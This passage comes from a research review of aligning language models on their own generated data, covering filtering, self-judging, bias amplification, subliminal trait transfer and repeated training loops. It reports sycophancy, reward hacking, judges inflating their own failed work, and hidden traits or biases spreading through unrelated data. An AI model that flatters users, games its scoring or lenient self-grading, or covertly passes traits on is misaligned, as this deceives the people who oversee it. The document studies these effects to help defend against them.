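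$$\mathrm{KL}(q^{+}\,\|\,p^{+})\le\log(1+V)$$

where $q^{+}$ is $q$ after filtering. If the instruction makes every acceptable answer more likely by the same factor, $V$ is zero and steering adds no distortion.

Suppose 40% of the answers about the partner's messages are acceptable. Half of these are flat refusals, and the other half refuse but also offer help with the worry behind the request. An instruction triples the probability of a flat refusal and doesn't change the probability of a more helpful one. The acceptance rate then doubles to 80%, but flat refusals now make up three quarters of the accepted answers. This adds 0.13 to the divergence, within the bound of $\ln 1.25\approx 0.22$. A safety classifier wouldn't detect this shift, since both kinds of refusal are safe.

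With steering, the filter rejected only 4.84% of the answers to harmful prompts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.16% from the 8-billion-parameter one. Much of the sorting was done before filtering, because the existing dataset already labeled the prompts as harmful and the instruction included that label. The method therefore shows that a model can refuse when told that a prompt is harmful, but not that it would have identified the harmful prompts itself.

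Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without steering. They drew five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B had a safety average (lower is better) of 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% it started with. Steering brought it to 4.5%. But the unsteered filter was very strict. If a model answers a prompt safely 40% of the time, all five answers will be safe in only about 1% of cases, so the training data came mostly from prompts the model already handled well. A filter that kept any safe answer would have retained 92% of prompts with that 40% rate, and might have done much better.

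### Results with the model's own answers

The safety average combines the model's rates of harmful answers on three tests with its rate of refusing harmless requests. The reasoning average covers four mathematics and science tests. In the table, "teacher" means training on the original SafeChain answers, and "own" means training on the model's own steered and filtered answers to SafeChain prompts. All figures are percentages.

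| Qwen3 model | Safety before | Teacher | Own | Reasoning before | Teacher | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.22 | 45.27 | 29.65 | 44.95 | 39.86 | 43.97 |
| 1.7B | 35.27 | 37.58 | 17.38 | 64.87 | 60.93 | 64.39 |
| 4B | 22.58 | 31.64 | 5.05 | 74.47 | 73.93 | 77.18 |
| 8B | 19.57 | 29.44 | 4.50 | 76.08 | 78.68 | 78.42 |
| 14B | 17.44 | 33.09 | 3.04 | 82.56 | 79.06 | 82.12 |
| 32B | 19.72 | 31.69 | 5.58 | 82.69 | 79.82 | 82.85 |

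Training on the model's own answers gave much better safety than training on SafeChain at every model size, usually with little loss of reasoning. But SafeChain seems to be a weak baseline, since it made every model except the smallest less safe. STAR-1, a set of 1,000 teacher-written examples that a language model had selected, did better, bringing the 8B model's safety average down to 15.44% (lower is safer). On a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 beat self-generated data on safety (13.59% against 19.09%) but reduced reasoning more.

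A swap between two models of similar size is better evidence that it matters which model wrote the training data. Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B both wrote answers with the refusal instruction, and each then trained on the other's answers. Qwen3's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points, compared with about half a point when it trained on its own answers. DeepSeek's safety average improved by 14.3 points, so a model can still learn safety from another model's data.

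The researchers also used the safety classifier as a scorer in RL. With RL, the smallest Qwen3 model averaged 37.0% on safety and 45.7% on reasoning. RL took 21.3 hours, while generating and filtering a fixed dataset and then training on it took about three.

The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data and graded the three harm tests, which is a weakness of the study. Lee and colleagues got nearly the same results when they filtered with a different classifier, WildGuard, so the method doesn't depend on a particular filter. But the test scores won't reflect any kind of harm that Llama Guard 3 misses. The researchers acknowledge that classifier errors can enter the training data and that the method may fail on base models without safety training. They tested only single questions, not long conversations or work with tools.

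### A filter cannot supply a missing answer

Filtering can't recover an answer that the model never generates, and very rare answers are almost as hard to obtain. If one answer in a thousand is right, a developer who samples eight answers will get a right one less than 1% of the time.

Mathematics allows a clean test of filtering because a filter can check solutions against the known answer. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) selected 22 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. They trained the model for three rounds on its own solutions to other problems. The model improved on at most two of the 22, whether the filter kept solutions with the correct answer or those that matched a majority of eight samples. When it trained on correct solutions from a stronger model, it improved on 8 to 11. The model had never solved ten of the 22 problems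 before training, and on those ten alone, the difference between training on its own solutions and on the stronger model's was not statistically significant.

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. In a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the model went from usually solving to usually failing 88 to 106 of them. Only about eight such changes would be expected by chance.

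In alignment there is often no known result to check answers against, and a filter can then make the data worse. In an invented example, a couple asks how to handle wedding gifts in a place where people open them in private after the guests have left. A model writes 90 answers, of which 70 assume the couple will open the gifts in front of everyone and 20 get the custom right. The judge has as little information about the custom as the model that wrote the answers, and it rates answers based on the more familiar custom higher. It accepts 90% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, so the share of right answers falls from 22% to 16%.

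That leaves 63 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so the wrong share rises from 78% to 84%. The filter has rejected more right answers (eight) than wrong ones (seven), although there were far fewer right ones to reject. In general,

$$\frac{\text{wrong after}}{\text{right after}}=\frac{\text{wrong before}}{\text{right before}}\times\frac{\text{acceptance rate of wrong answers}}{\text{acceptance rate of right answers}}$$

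In the example, $3.5\times 1.5=5.25$ wrong answers pass the filter for every right one, so 84% of the filtered data is wrong. A filter improves the data only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and even then the improvement may be too small. If the two acceptance rates were reversed, 42 wrong answers and 18 right ones would pass, and 70% of the data would still be wrong.

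Filtering by agreement would do worse here, because if the model answered nine more times with the same mix of errors, the majority answer would be the wrong custom about 97% of the time.

Similarly, Africa and Mani prove that keeping only the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Choosing from a larger number of answers makes the fault more common still. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to have the fault, selection makes it less common.

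They also tested filters on models first trained to misbehave. One group was sycophantic: it confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The models then trained on their own new answers. When the filter chose the answer that the model considered most probable, sycophancy rose by 4.2 percentage points on average. Without selection, it fell by 0.7 points, which suggests that selection caused the increase. Filtering with an outside reward model also increased sycophancy.

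By contrast, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) usually became less common, even without selection. In most of the tests, scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, so Africa and Mani attribute much of the change to training on the model's own text rather than to the selection. Sycophancy rose mainly in base models and hardly changed on average in Llama models that already had instruction training. One round of filtering may therefore not strengthen a fault, but developers can't assume that it has no effect.

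### Judges that overrate a model's own text

Self-judging is risky if models score their own answers too generously. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, criticise and revise their own answers for up to ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher.

In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that no longer have diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. After two revisions, which mostly replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4 gave its translation a perfect score. A human rater scored it at −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, the same as before the revisions.

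The same happened on average. A graduate student checked 50 translations from the first and last rounds for each of three models and found no measurable improvement, but GPT-4's overestimate of its own work grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The revised translations did become more fluent, according to an automatic measure. Translations did improve when the feedback came from a system that could see a correct translation.

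The researchers also had models choose the best of several translations, as a developer would when filtering data. Llama 2 7B overrated its work by 8.8 points when it wrote one translation and by 20.9 points when it chose the best of 32. Some of this increase would appear with any unreliable judge, because the highest of 32 scores is usually one that is too high.

These models are old, and researchers have since found problems with how earlier studies measured self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a fair test needs an independent judgment of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add that a model may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer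 to the same question. The judge voted for that answer nearly as often, which accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. The remaining self-preference was largest in some of the bigger models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

This correction is less reassuring for self-generated data than it looks. The same model writes and judges all the candidates, so the filter depends on whether the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Whether it would judge another model's answers as leniently hardly matters. The results of Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the model's judgments are least reliable on the questions it gets wrong itself, where a filter is most needed.

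Newer models still favor their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether computer programs would pass specific tests, which is a matter of fact. GPT-5 judged 97% of cases correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had written it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. Part of GPT-5's ratio may reflect difficulty, since programs that a strong model gets wrong could be unusually hard to check. However, the researchers report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

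Some models underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared judges on the Arena-Hard queries and found self-bias ranging from −38% to +90%. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge, preferably on the kind of data it will filter.

The cause of self-preference is also in dispute. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes earlier studies that link it to models recognising their own writing, and others that link it to a preference for predictable text. If predictability is the cause, a self-judging filter will tend to favour whatever the model generates most often, which in the wedding example is the wrong custom.

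### When a bias comes with better answers

A judge can strengthen a model's bias without sharing it. In the wedding example, the judge might favor no particular custom and simply score clear, detailed answers higher. If the model writes more clearly about the custom it knows best, answers about that custom will still score higher.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this with a harmless bias in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness to create the preference data.

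When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the good answers contained the word, so in 41% of the training pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in just 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced much the same pattern. A preference label records which answer is better but not why, so training rewarded the word along with the quality. After either RL or DPO, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Having a reward model choose the best of 16 answers, with no further training, raised it to 60%.

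The same selection strengthened nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation. Four outside reward models also strengthened the bias when they chose among this model's answers, even though they preferred answers without "AI" when quality was similar. An independent judge therefore doesn't protect against the bias if the better answers are the biased ones. The preference data can also spread the bias to another model. Qwen3-4B's answers showed no link between quality and the word "AI", but its use of the word rose from 10% to 21% when it trained with a reward model based on the biased preferences.

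Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked bias to quality, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. It seems likely to arise in the cultural case, because models are trained on far more text about some customs than others, which would create a difference in quality without anyone planting it.

The remedies they tried had a price. Three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading signals gave these results, where the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the model before training:

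| Reward model | Answers with the bias, at most | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited the bias also prevented most of the improvement. Repeatedly collecting new preferences from the latest model and retraining the reward model slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but it also slowed the improvement in quality. A test for detecting the problem had a false positive rate of 56%. Selection left the bias unchanged only when the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, which requires changing how the model writes rather than the filter.

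## How biases and gaps enter the data

Filtering can't add topics the model never raised or remove biases that don't show in the wording. These gaps and hidden biases can arise in a single round of generation and training, as can the more familiar problem of a model repeating its own stereotypes.

### Topics the model rarely raises

Suppose a developer has a model write privacy dilemmas, and on average one in 10,000 concerns a family that shares a single phone. The probability that a set of 10,000 dilemmas contains none of these is

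$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

If each prompt has probability $p$ of covering a topic, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all miss it is about $e^{-np}$. If one prompt in 10,000 were a dilemma about a shared phone, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and a million to expect a hundred.

There may be many such topics. If 1,000 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, they would make up a tenth of everything the model writes. A set of 10,000 prompts would still miss about 370 of them and include about 370 others only once. These gaps do harm when users raise a topic more often than the model does. If one in 500 real privacy questions involved a shared phone, a service that answers a million privacy questions would get 2,000 about a situation that may be missing from its training data.

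Sampling settings can remove a topic from the data. With top-p sampling, a model picks each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach some total, such as 90%. If every token that could lead to a topic such as shared phones falls outside that set, the model will never mention the topic, however many prompts it is given.

Omissions are easiest to count where experts have already listed the categories. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash break subjects down into categories and compared the results with six expert classifications. On its first attempt, Gemini covered about half of the experts' categories. When it made several proposals for each branch and then criticised and corrected them, it covered about three quarters. A developer can evidently recover some missing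 categories by asking again. The rest are harder to recover, because a developer without the experts' list would not know what was missing.

### Larger datasets repeat themselves

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified* (earlier titled *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*), studied what happens when a model generates more and more preference data. For each query from an existing dataset, a base model described a helpful and a harmful assistant, then answered as each. The model therefore supplied the answers and, in effect, the labels. The researchers used these pairs of answers to adjust the model's internal activations rather than to train it.

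As the number of pairs grew, the answers became more alike. An outside reward model scored the helpful answers lower, and the gap between helpful and harmful ones shrank. Adila and colleagues concluded that generating such data on the scale DPO needs would probably be counterproductive. The cause is unclear. If the samples are independent and the model doesn't change, the size of the set should not affect their average quality or their average distance from one another. Perhaps the larger sets contained more answers to the same queries.

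Near-duplicates can accumulate as a model generates more data. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions at a time in 200 separate conversations. In the last 50 conversations, 34% of the questions nearly duplicated one from the first 50. The figure was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so a developer can't assume that a sample size that works for one subject will work for another.

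The researchers then had the model discard ideas it rated as obvious, rejected new ideas that were too close to stored ones, and kept rewriting the prompt to ask for neglected categories. In a comparison over several runs, these steps cut the share of near-duplicates from 5.6% to zero, which is almost guaranteed when the method rejects near-duplicates. The range of ideas also became more reliable, with 17 or 18 clusters in every run, compared with 2 to 17 under plain prompting. They did not train a model on the results.

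Generated answers can be narrower than human answers to the same questions. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared people's answers to a varied set of questions with answers from 12 models. On a measure that falls when answers share more phrases, people scored 89.15 and the models 79.60. The models' vocabulary also grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. The models' answers were about three times as long, which may explain part of the overlap in wording. They also varied less in meaning, but this gap was much smaller (0.971 for people and 0.951 for models, on a scale from 0 to 1).

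Schaffelder and Gatt then trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to the human-written questions. They measured how predictable its new answers were to the original model using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose from at each step. Perplexity fell from 1.30 to 1.26, so one round narrowed the model only slightly. It rose to 1.38 when the training answers came from four models, and to 2.68 when they came from people. Using several generators therefore seems to help, though higher perplexity can also mean that the answers differ from the original model's rather than that they are more varied.

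### Biases that show in the text

Suppose a model writes biographies of nurses and uses "she" for 92% of them. Training on a faithful sample of this text would preserve the bias but, on average, not increase it. At the start of training, the average adjustment to the model is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

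Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ in response to prompt $x$, and $\nabla$ is the rate of change with respect to the model's parameters. Training on each biography shifts the parameters in some direction, but these shifts cancel out over many faithful samples.

The bias grows if the data differs from what the model would normally write. Top-p sampling at 90% would have this effect. It draws only from the likeliest words that together reach 90% probability, and "she" reaches that total alone, so every nurse in the data would be a woman. Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling favour likely words more strongly, has a milder effect. At Schaffelder and Gatt's temperature of 0.7, a model that would normally choose between two words 70% to 30% chooses the likelier one 77% of the time. A filter or a hidden instruction can also shift the data.

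Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training on generated data makes a model rely more on a shortcut. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This fails for "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". The researchers used MultiNLI, a general dataset, for training and to measure overall skill. They measured reliance on such shortcuts with HANS, a test designed so that the shortcuts fail.

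Researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to classify sentence pairs and another to write new pairs for a given label, so the generated data came from the same base model as the classifier. They expected further training on the generated pairs to raise the classifier's scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS. This happened clearly in only one of six settings, where the classifier had started with 20,000 human-written examples. In the setting with the most human data, the HANS score also dropped, but not steadily as the amount of generated data increased. Extra human-written data usually raised HANS scores more than generated data did, or lowered them less.

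The effect may have been so weak because the shortcut was hardly more reliable in the generated data than in the human-written data. Complete word overlap occurred in 3.9% of the generated pairs labelled "implies", compared with 1.6% of the human-written ones. But among all pairs with complete overlap, about 92% of the generated ones and 90% of the human-written ones were labelled "implies". When Zhang and Pavlick instead selected generated pairs in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the HANS cases that contradict it fell towards zero. Generated data can therefore create a severe blind spot, but the unselected data was far less biased.

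Bias in generated text can also do harm when developers use the text to train a model for a different task. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to identify people's professions from their biographies, using a mixture of real biographies and ones it had written itself, which made up 5% to 50% of the total. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's.

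Most of the generated biographies were biased on purpose, so this experiment is limited evidence about ordinary self-generated data. But one version used neutral prompts that gave no gender cues and didn't balance men and women. Even so, this version produced the largest gender disparities on a separate test in which the models recommended candidates for jobs.

Li and colleagues also generated data with cultural biases, and its effects depended on the task. With 10% or 20% generated data, the model usually got better at tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but it got worse at closely related ones, such as detecting misogyny. When generated data made up 20% or 50% of the total, the share of negative adjectives rose in stories about Arab characters and fell in stories about Spanish characters.

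### Biases that no reader can find

A careful reader would notice if every nurse in a dataset were a woman. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too (described in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning.

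*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers' filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number sequences, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Vo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using a filter that passed only digits, spaces and punctuation. When asked to choose an animal, the students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers, while the original model did so in none of 300. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because much of their output passed the filter, so the rate may not be typical.

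Cloud and colleagues found that transmission depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, or at least behaving very similarly. Self-training always meets this condition. Blank and colleagues explain why it matters. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a nearly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built on the same model learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also changes what it says about cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, the effect almost disappeared. When they added the direction without any instruction, the student acquired the trait. Other models represent cats differently, so the same numbers don't have the same effect on them.

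Self-generated data carries this risk when the copy of the model that writes it has been changed, as it is by the hidden instructions that many alignment pipelines use. A model that trains on its own unaltered output already has every trait the text could carry. But an instruction to refuse harmful requests might also make the copy more suspicious of users in general, and the student could learn both traits even if a filter removed every remark that showed suspicion. This is an inference, because the main experiments used animal preferences, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones.

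Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model frozen and trains a small set of added numbers. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. In one case, wolves appeared in 50.4% of a student's answers with the original system prompt and 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds that larger LoRA add-ons also transmit the trait if the student sees enough different examples. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the separate problem that counting mentions of owls can't distinguish a preference for owls from a greater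 tendency to mention them.

In August 2026, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, by Cho, Kim and colleagues, reported that social biases can pass between model families too. They trained students on data from a deliberately biased teacher, after removing every example that mentioned the group the bias concerned. They then tested the students on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In the part they used, a question might ask who committed a crime when the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". Their score rises when a model chooses the stereotyped answer instead. The table shows the average change in this score over four biases.

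| Student | Data from its own model family | Data from a Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +19.27 | +6.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +13.54 | −2.69 |

A shared base was therefore not necessary, but it made a large difference. Data from another family had about a third of the effect on Mistral and, on average, didn't increase OLMo's bias. The kind of text may explain why any bias transferred between families. As Vo and colleagues report, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, also used ordinary language to transfer traits between different models, and suggested that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to do so because they used numbers.

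A student that writes all of its own training text can still pick up another model's traits if that model does the grading. Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's hidden traits can reach a model through the scores the model receives during RL.

### When generated data corrects human data

Generated data isn't always more biased than the data it replaces. Cho and colleagues found that data from an unaltered teacher lowered Llama 3.1 8B's bias score by 3.4 to 7.9 points, while a control set of ordinary stories left it almost unchanged (+0.89). The shortcut that Zhang and Pavlick studied was already common in the human-written dataset MultiNLI. They argue that a large model's broad knowledge may correct some human biases while its less varied writing reinforces others, but they don't settle which effect is stronger.

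Human datasets also have gaps. Davidson and colleagues compared generated data with existing datasets in law, mathematics, computer security and general knowledge. The existing datasets almost always covered fewer categories than the data from their full system, in which Gemini first mapped the subject and then wrote examples for each part. But Gemini also wrote the categories used for the comparison. A human example on a topic missing from those categories would not have counted toward coverage, so the comparison can't reveal topics that Gemini itself missed.

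A developer can combine human-written and model-generated data by having a model rewrite real texts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used this approach to remove toxic language from online posts. The rewritten posts were far more varied than conversations a model had generated freely, and slightly more varied than the originals. Because the topics come from the people who wrote the original texts, any topics they left out are also missing from the rewritten data.

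A generator can correct less in subjects where it is less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 57% of law exam questions correctly, and the critic step rejected 61% of the examples it generated from them. When Davidson and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 3 4B on this data, adding more of the simpler examples improved its score, but more of the difficult ones did not.

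## Whether repeated rounds strengthen a bias

Developers often run more than one round of generation and training. In each round, the current model writes data, a filter or judge may select from it, and a model trains on what is left. The newly trained model then writes the data for the next round. If each round made a small bias slightly larger, ten rounds could make it serious.

In each round of this loop, the developer can restart from the original model, so that only the data carries anything over from the previous round. If the developer instead continues training the latest model, changes to its parameters accumulate as well.

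### Loops without selection

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses photos of women who work in hospitals to explain when a feedback loop is stable. Suppose two thirds of the women are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos tells them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label will label all of them nurses, and the next model will learn from those labels. But a model that samples labels in the original proportions will label two thirds of them nurses, so the bias stays the same.

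Their theorem covers loops in which every round adds $m$ examples from people and $k$ from the latest model to the training data. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data, and let $B$ be the model's excess bias, compared with the human data, once the loop has settled. The human examples have no excess bias, the model's examples have an excess of $B$, and training adds at most $\delta$. So

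$$B\le\frac{k}{m+k}\,B+\delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If each round of training can shift the bias by 2 percentage points and the model writes 80% of the new examples, the excess can't pass 10 points, however many rounds there are. If the model writes half of them, the limit is 4 points. With no human examples ($m = 0$), there is no limit.

How much drift occurs depends on how the model generates. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 to complete sentences, restarting the training each round. The model wrote 80% of the new examples. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, which they used as a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. In another experiment, a model labelled people in photos of activities that the dataset associated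 with women. About 70% of the people in these photos were women, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%.

Alignment pipelines normally sample their answers, but often at a temperature below 1, which favours likely words, and this effect compounds over repeated rounds. If a model would choose between two words with odds $o$, and each round samples at temperature $\tau$ and trains the next model to copy the result exactly, the odds after $t$ rounds are $o^{1/\tau^t}$. After five rounds, a preference of 70% to 30% becomes 81% to 19% at a temperature of 0.9, and more than 99% to 1% at 0.7, the temperature in Schaffelder and Gatt's one-round experiment. Real models copy less exactly, but repeated rounds can evidently favour the common answer even without filtering.

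### What selection adds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse loops in which a person or model picks one of several outputs for the next training set. The chance of picking output $y$ rises with its score $r(y)$, in proportion to $e^{r(y)}$. When there are many outputs to choose from, and the next model copies the selection exactly, one round changes the model's distribution from $p_t$ to

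$$p_{t+1}(y)=\frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so if one answer scores higher than another, each round multiplies the odds of the first over the second by the same factor.

A yes-or-no filter does this too. In the wedding example, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 3.5 to 1, and the judge accepted wrong answers 1.5 times as often as right ones. If the judge doesn't improve, the ratio grows to 5.25 to 1 after one round, 7.9 to 1 after two and 11.8 to 1 after three. The last column below shows the same loop with a judge that accepts right answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones.

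| Rounds | Wrong answers, judge favours them | Wrong answers, judge favours right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 84% | 70% |
| 2 | 89% | 61% |
| 3 | 92% | 51% |
| 4 | 95% | 41% |

Several rounds of training can correct a model if the judge is even slightly better than chance, or ruin it if the judge is slightly worse than chance.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that $t$ rounds of this selection have the same effect as a single run of RL in which the penalty for moving away from the original model has weight $1/t$. The penalty therefore shrinks with each round, and in the long run the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the original could already write. It stops producing even good answers that score slightly lower.

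Selecting training data by a score can create a bias towards a group even if the score isn't based on group membership. In an experiment with small images of animals and vehicles, the researchers selected the images that a classifier could identify with the most confidence. Confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more and more uneven over repeated rounds. The mix stayed roughly balanced when two thirds of each training set consisted of real images. The experiments didn't include language models.

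### When a model rewards its own confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory. It studies a loop in which the model scores its own answers and continues training on the scores, with no outside feedback, and proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially.

The score in their analysis is the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer, so the model rewards itself for answers it was already likely to give. Let $y_T^*$ be the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$ after $T$ rounds, with $n$ training examples per round. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem states that with high probability

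$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\varepsilon\right]\lesssim\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\rho^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model does not yet put nearly all its probability on its most likely answer. On the right, $\kappa_0$ measures the original model's uncertainty as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks as $T$ grows because $\rho$ is less than 1.

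The proof assumes that training can reach the ideal model for each round. It also assumes that the favourite answer has a probability of at least $c$ and leads the runner-up by a fixed margin, $\gamma$ on a log scale, for every prompt and in every round. These are strong conditions for long answers. If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. With $c$ that small, the bound would be informative only with more than a billion examples per round.

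The larger problem is that $y_T^*$ is the answer the model is most likely to give, which may not be the correct one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The original model's uncertainty fades, but its preferences can survive. Suppose the wedding question has only two possible answers. A model that gives the wrong one 78% of the time has a $\kappa_0$ of 1.3, and a model that gives each answer half the time has a $\kappa_0$ of 2, so under the theorem the confidently wrong model is the better starting point.

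Working through the update makes this clearer. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the ideal result of one round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the odds. The wrong answer's share rises from 78% to 92% after one round and to 99% after two. A model that started with 78% on the right answer would improve just as quickly. Self-rewarding can work well where the model's most common answer is usually right, as it often is in mathematics. Where that answer is biased, repeated rounds would strengthen the bias, although Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

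### Model collapse

Repeated training can also cause a more general kind of damage called model collapse, in which rare words and phrasings disappear and the model's outputs become increasingly alike.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten rounds on text the models had written themselves, restarting each time and using 50,000 passages per round. They grouped sentence constructions by how common they were and measured how much variety survived in each group. In Llama 2's unfiltered text, the most common quarter of constructions kept 88% of its original variety, while the rarest quarter kept 32%.

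Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four rounds on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted about nine. The share of regular forms in a set of English verbs also rose from 62% to 87%, with forms such as "wringed" replacing "wrung" within three rounds. The restarted model had already learned the irregular forms at the start of every round, but the data it received pushed it towards the common pattern. The loop therefore strengthened an existing tendency without any filter. The change in verb endings is harmless, but a model might also lose a custom that its training text rarely mentions.

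### Planted traits usually fade

A direct test of whether harmful traits grow comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and emotional way of talking
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- hopelessness
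- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about shares in the chip company Nvidia
- misalignment, which they planted with examples of reckless financial advice.

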